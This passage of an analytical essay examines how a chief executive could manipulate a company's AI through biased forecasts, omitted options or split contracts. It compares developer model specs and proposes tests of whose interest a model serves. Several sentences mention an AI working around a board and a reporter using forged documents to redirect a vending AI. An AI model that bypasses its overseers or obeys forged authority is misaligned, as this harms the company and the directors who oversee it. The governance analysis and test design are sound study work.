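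In the model, she can assess half of all deals correctly without help. If an AI could correctly assess 36% of the others, she would need the board for 32% of deals instead of 50%. She would therefore have less reason to share information with the directors, and they would find it harder to judge her.

Ferreira and Li conclude that shareholders would respond by choosing a friendlier board, because a chief executive confides more readily in a board that sometimes keeps her even when a better candidate is available. Her job becomes safer and her pay falls. When the AI solves problems in place of the board, the lower pay cancels out the benefit of the safer job, so she is no better off, and the company loses value. An AI that improves the chief executive's skill also leads to a friendlier board and lower pay, but it adds value. The overall effect on the company could be positive or negative.

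Giving the board its own AI reduces the loss of monitoring. It reverses the loss only if AI helps directors much more than it helps the chief executive.

These results are theoretical and depend partly on the assumption that the consultation is private. A firm-loyal AI could let Ferriby's outside directors see what Calder asks it. But by the model's logic, she would then ask it less. She could turn to a private AI instead, since Ferreira and Li assume that a company cannot stop its chief executive from using one.

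Ferreira and Li also describe a model by Chen and Han (2026) in which a chief executive has biased aims. AI gives her more detailed and precise information, which leaves more room for biased decisions and worsens the agency problem. Calder, for example, could ask for forty honest forecasts of the new pump, each with slightly different assumptions, and show the board the one that favoured her plan.

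A chief executive with an AI might also mislead the board without intending to. In experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), which Ferreira and Li cite, people largely stopped saying "I don't know" when an AI answer was available. They gave more answers and were right less often, but became much more confident.

Many boards now face a version of Ferriby's choice when they decide whether to replace staff with AI. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that the answer can depend on how far ahead directors look, since workers whose jobs disappeared long ago may no longer count as the company's employees. If Calder asked to compare the options by Ferriby's condition in thirty years, when most of today's machinists will have retired, their rents would no longer count, and SAFE would beat KEEP THE PLANT by 100 to 95 without her changing any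 of the figures.

The article recommends that boards go beyond the legal minimum by explaining their plans, listening to employees and retraining them where possible. At Ferriby, consulting employees would also give the AI an estimate of the machinists' losses that did not come from Calder's office.

### Three instructions

Ferriby's board could tell its AI to maximise a stated quantity, such as firm value. The AI would then prefer SAFE regardless of who asked, and anyone with the same figures could check its arithmetic. But Calder could still change the AI's preference by overstating the pump's chance of success by three percentage points.

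She could also change the list of plans. If her office never mentioned the supplier's offer, SAFE would disappear from the comparison, and GAMBLE and KEEP THE PLANT would tie at 95. Raising the pump's chances by one percentage point would then put GAMBLE ahead, at 96.7. An AI that can look for plans itself, or receive them from the outside directors, is harder to steer this way. But if the quantity is its only goal, it may also work around the board, as Costa did at Spring Media.

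The board could instead tell the AI to follow the board's recorded decisions. That matches the law's division of power, lets the directors change their minds and means the AI doesn't need a theory of the corporation. But the directors may meet six times a year, while the AI may get hundreds of requests a day. The board's decisions will not cover most of those requests, and Calder will decide those instead.

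She can also exploit the wording of a rule. Suppose the board must approve any contract above $500,000, and she wants to pay a supplier $1.2 million. She could ask the AI to draw up three contracts for $400,000 each. An AI that followed only the rule's wording would do it, while one that followed its purpose would send all three contracts to the board.

Calder can also influence what goes into the record. Her office prepares the papers and probably the minutes, and at a meeting of three directors she needs only one ally to pass a resolution. The AI could check that the resolution was genuine and that enough directors were present, but it would still have to carry out a poor decision the directors had properly made.

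Under a more modest instruction, the AI would refuse only what no account of the corporate interest could justify. It would reject the worthless machine and help with any of the three plans. This instruction is the least likely to obstruct honest business, but Calder can exploit the range of defensible justifications. Suppose the machine works and is worth $400,000, but honest valuations range from $300,000 to $500,000. If she charges Ferriby $500,000, the price is defensible and she gains $100,000 at Ferriby's expense, less her own share of the loss. She can take more when an asset is harder to value, because the range of defensible prices is wider.

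A rule requiring independent approval for every deal in which an insider has a personal stake would cover that sale whatever the price, but not a plan that benefits her only through the value of her shares or her enjoyment of the job.

| Instruction | Effect on the three plans | What Calder can still manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise firm value | Selects SAFE | The estimates, the time horizon and the list of plans |
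| Follow the board's recorded decisions | Selects whichever plan the board chose | The board's papers, gaps in the record and the wording of resolutions |
| Refuse what no account could justify | Allows all three | The reasons and valuations offered for a plan |

The board could combine them by choosing the quantity and recording its choice, having the AI rank plans and send the ranking to all five directors, and telling the AI to refuse unapproved deals that enrich an insider. Calder would then have to persuade or deceive the directors as well as the AI. She could still do so with false estimates, because the ranking, the board's decision and the AI's refusals would all depend on those estimates.

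### What developers tell their models about companies

A company that uses a commercial model adds its own instructions to the developer's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It lists three kinds of principal, meaning those on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic; "operators", who build Claude into a product or service; and users, who talk to it.

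Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. It should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is "plausibly a legitimate business reason" for it, even if the reason is unstated. For example, an airline might tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee given that instruction would assume that the airline did not want to seem to be predicting delays, and would comply. Operators get less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be.

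This resembles the business judgment rule and makes sense for similar reasons. The AI often lacks the background to judge an instruction, and a company could not work with an assistant that asked it to justify every one. At Ferriby, all three plans have a plausible business reason, so the passage would allow Claude to help with any of them. Recording a worthless machine at $500,000 would be false accounting, which falls under the exception for illegal instructions.

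Under the legal rule, a court defers to a board that was informed and had no personal stake. Askell and colleagues instead tell Claude to identify operators and users by their role in the conversation, not by what kind of entity they are. If Calder's office writes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, that office gets the trust due to an employer whether or not the board agrees. Ferriby could reduce this problem by putting the outside directors in charge of the system prompt and giving Calder access only as a user.

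Under the same text, Claude should treat instructions inside a document as information, not as commands, which affects how an AI could follow recorded decisions. A forged resolution that Calder uploaded would therefore not bind Claude, and a genuine one would bind it only if the operator had told it to follow resolutions and given it a way to verify them.

Claude should also be more careful with unverified messages that loosen its limits than with those that tighten them. This default makes sense for payments, since stopping one usually does less damage than releasing it, but it works less well for information. If Calder told the AI to stop sending forecasts to the outside directors, the request would look like a restriction but would give her more power.

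Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they accept strict rules where not having them would encourage manipulation. An executive's personal dealings with the company seem to be such a case. If a rule sends all such dealings to independent directors, the AI does not have to decide whether Calder's explanation is sincere.

OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions from the company, from developers who build on its models and from users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one that it wants models to pursue autonomously. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025) also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. The March document says that the opening statement of goals helps to resolve ambiguity and is not a direct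 instruction. OpenAI therefore chose not to tell its models to work out what serves its mission and act on the answer.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The company still sets the outer boundaries, while developers direct applications and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

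Under the new text, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. Both points count against splitting Calder's contract into three. Mowshowitz also quotes a warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, but should not treat its own prediction as a decision the person has already made.

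This is good advice when the AI serves an individual, because that person can listen and answer. Ferriby can answer only through someone who holds office there. If the AI tells Calder that GAMBLE may hurt the company and she replies that the company accepts the risk, the AI has consulted the person with an interest in the gamble. The advice would protect Ferriby better if the developer's instructions named the directors who must answer on a decision that large.

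Neither Anthropic's three kinds of principal nor OpenAI's chain of command separates a company's board from its chief executive, and neither ranking depends on any of the three accounts of the corporate interest. That is understandable, since charities, public agencies and self-employed people also use the same models. A company has to distinguish its board from its chief executive in its own instructions.

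Outsiders may never see those instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a LessWrong post, includes the worry that a good public specification would be "cold comfort" if a laboratory's internal models had orders to maximise shareholder value or act in the laboratory's interest. The order to maximise shareholder value would be enough to select one of Ferriby's plans, but the order to act in the laboratory's interest would first need a definition of that interest.

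### Testing which account a model follows

The vending-machine experiments do not distinguish the three accounts. Vending-Bench scored its models only on a bank balance, so it could not show whose losses a model would consider. The Wall Street Journal's reporter used forged documents to change the business's apparent goal, which tested whether the AI could recognise authority. Neither experiment included a conflict between a chief executive's private wish and the interest of a company with lenders and employees.

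A better test could use Ferriby's figures. The tester would tell a model to serve the company, show it the three plans under neutral labels, and ask it many times to choose one. Choosing GAMBLE would suggest that the model was pursuing equity value, SAFE would suggest firm value, and KEEP THE PLANT would suggest the team total.

A model might choose GAMBLE because it favors risk in general, so the tester could repeat the question without Ferriby's debt. SAFE would then have the highest equity value, and a model pursuing equity value should switch to it. A model pursuing the team total should still keep the plant, and one that favors risk would stay with GAMBLE. To distinguish a model pursuing the firm's survival from one pursuing its value, the tester could add the case in which Ferriby is worth more dissolved than operating.

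A test of loyalty would keep the figures the same and add Calder's wishes. If a model recommended SAFE in 70 trials out of 100 when she said nothing, but in only 40 when she asked for GAMBLE, her request would probably account for most of the difference. The tester could then have her give a business reason instead of simply asking, and see whether the model recommended GAMBLE more often. In a final version, the model would find an engineer's file that contradicted her forecast, and the tester would record whether the model told the outside directors.
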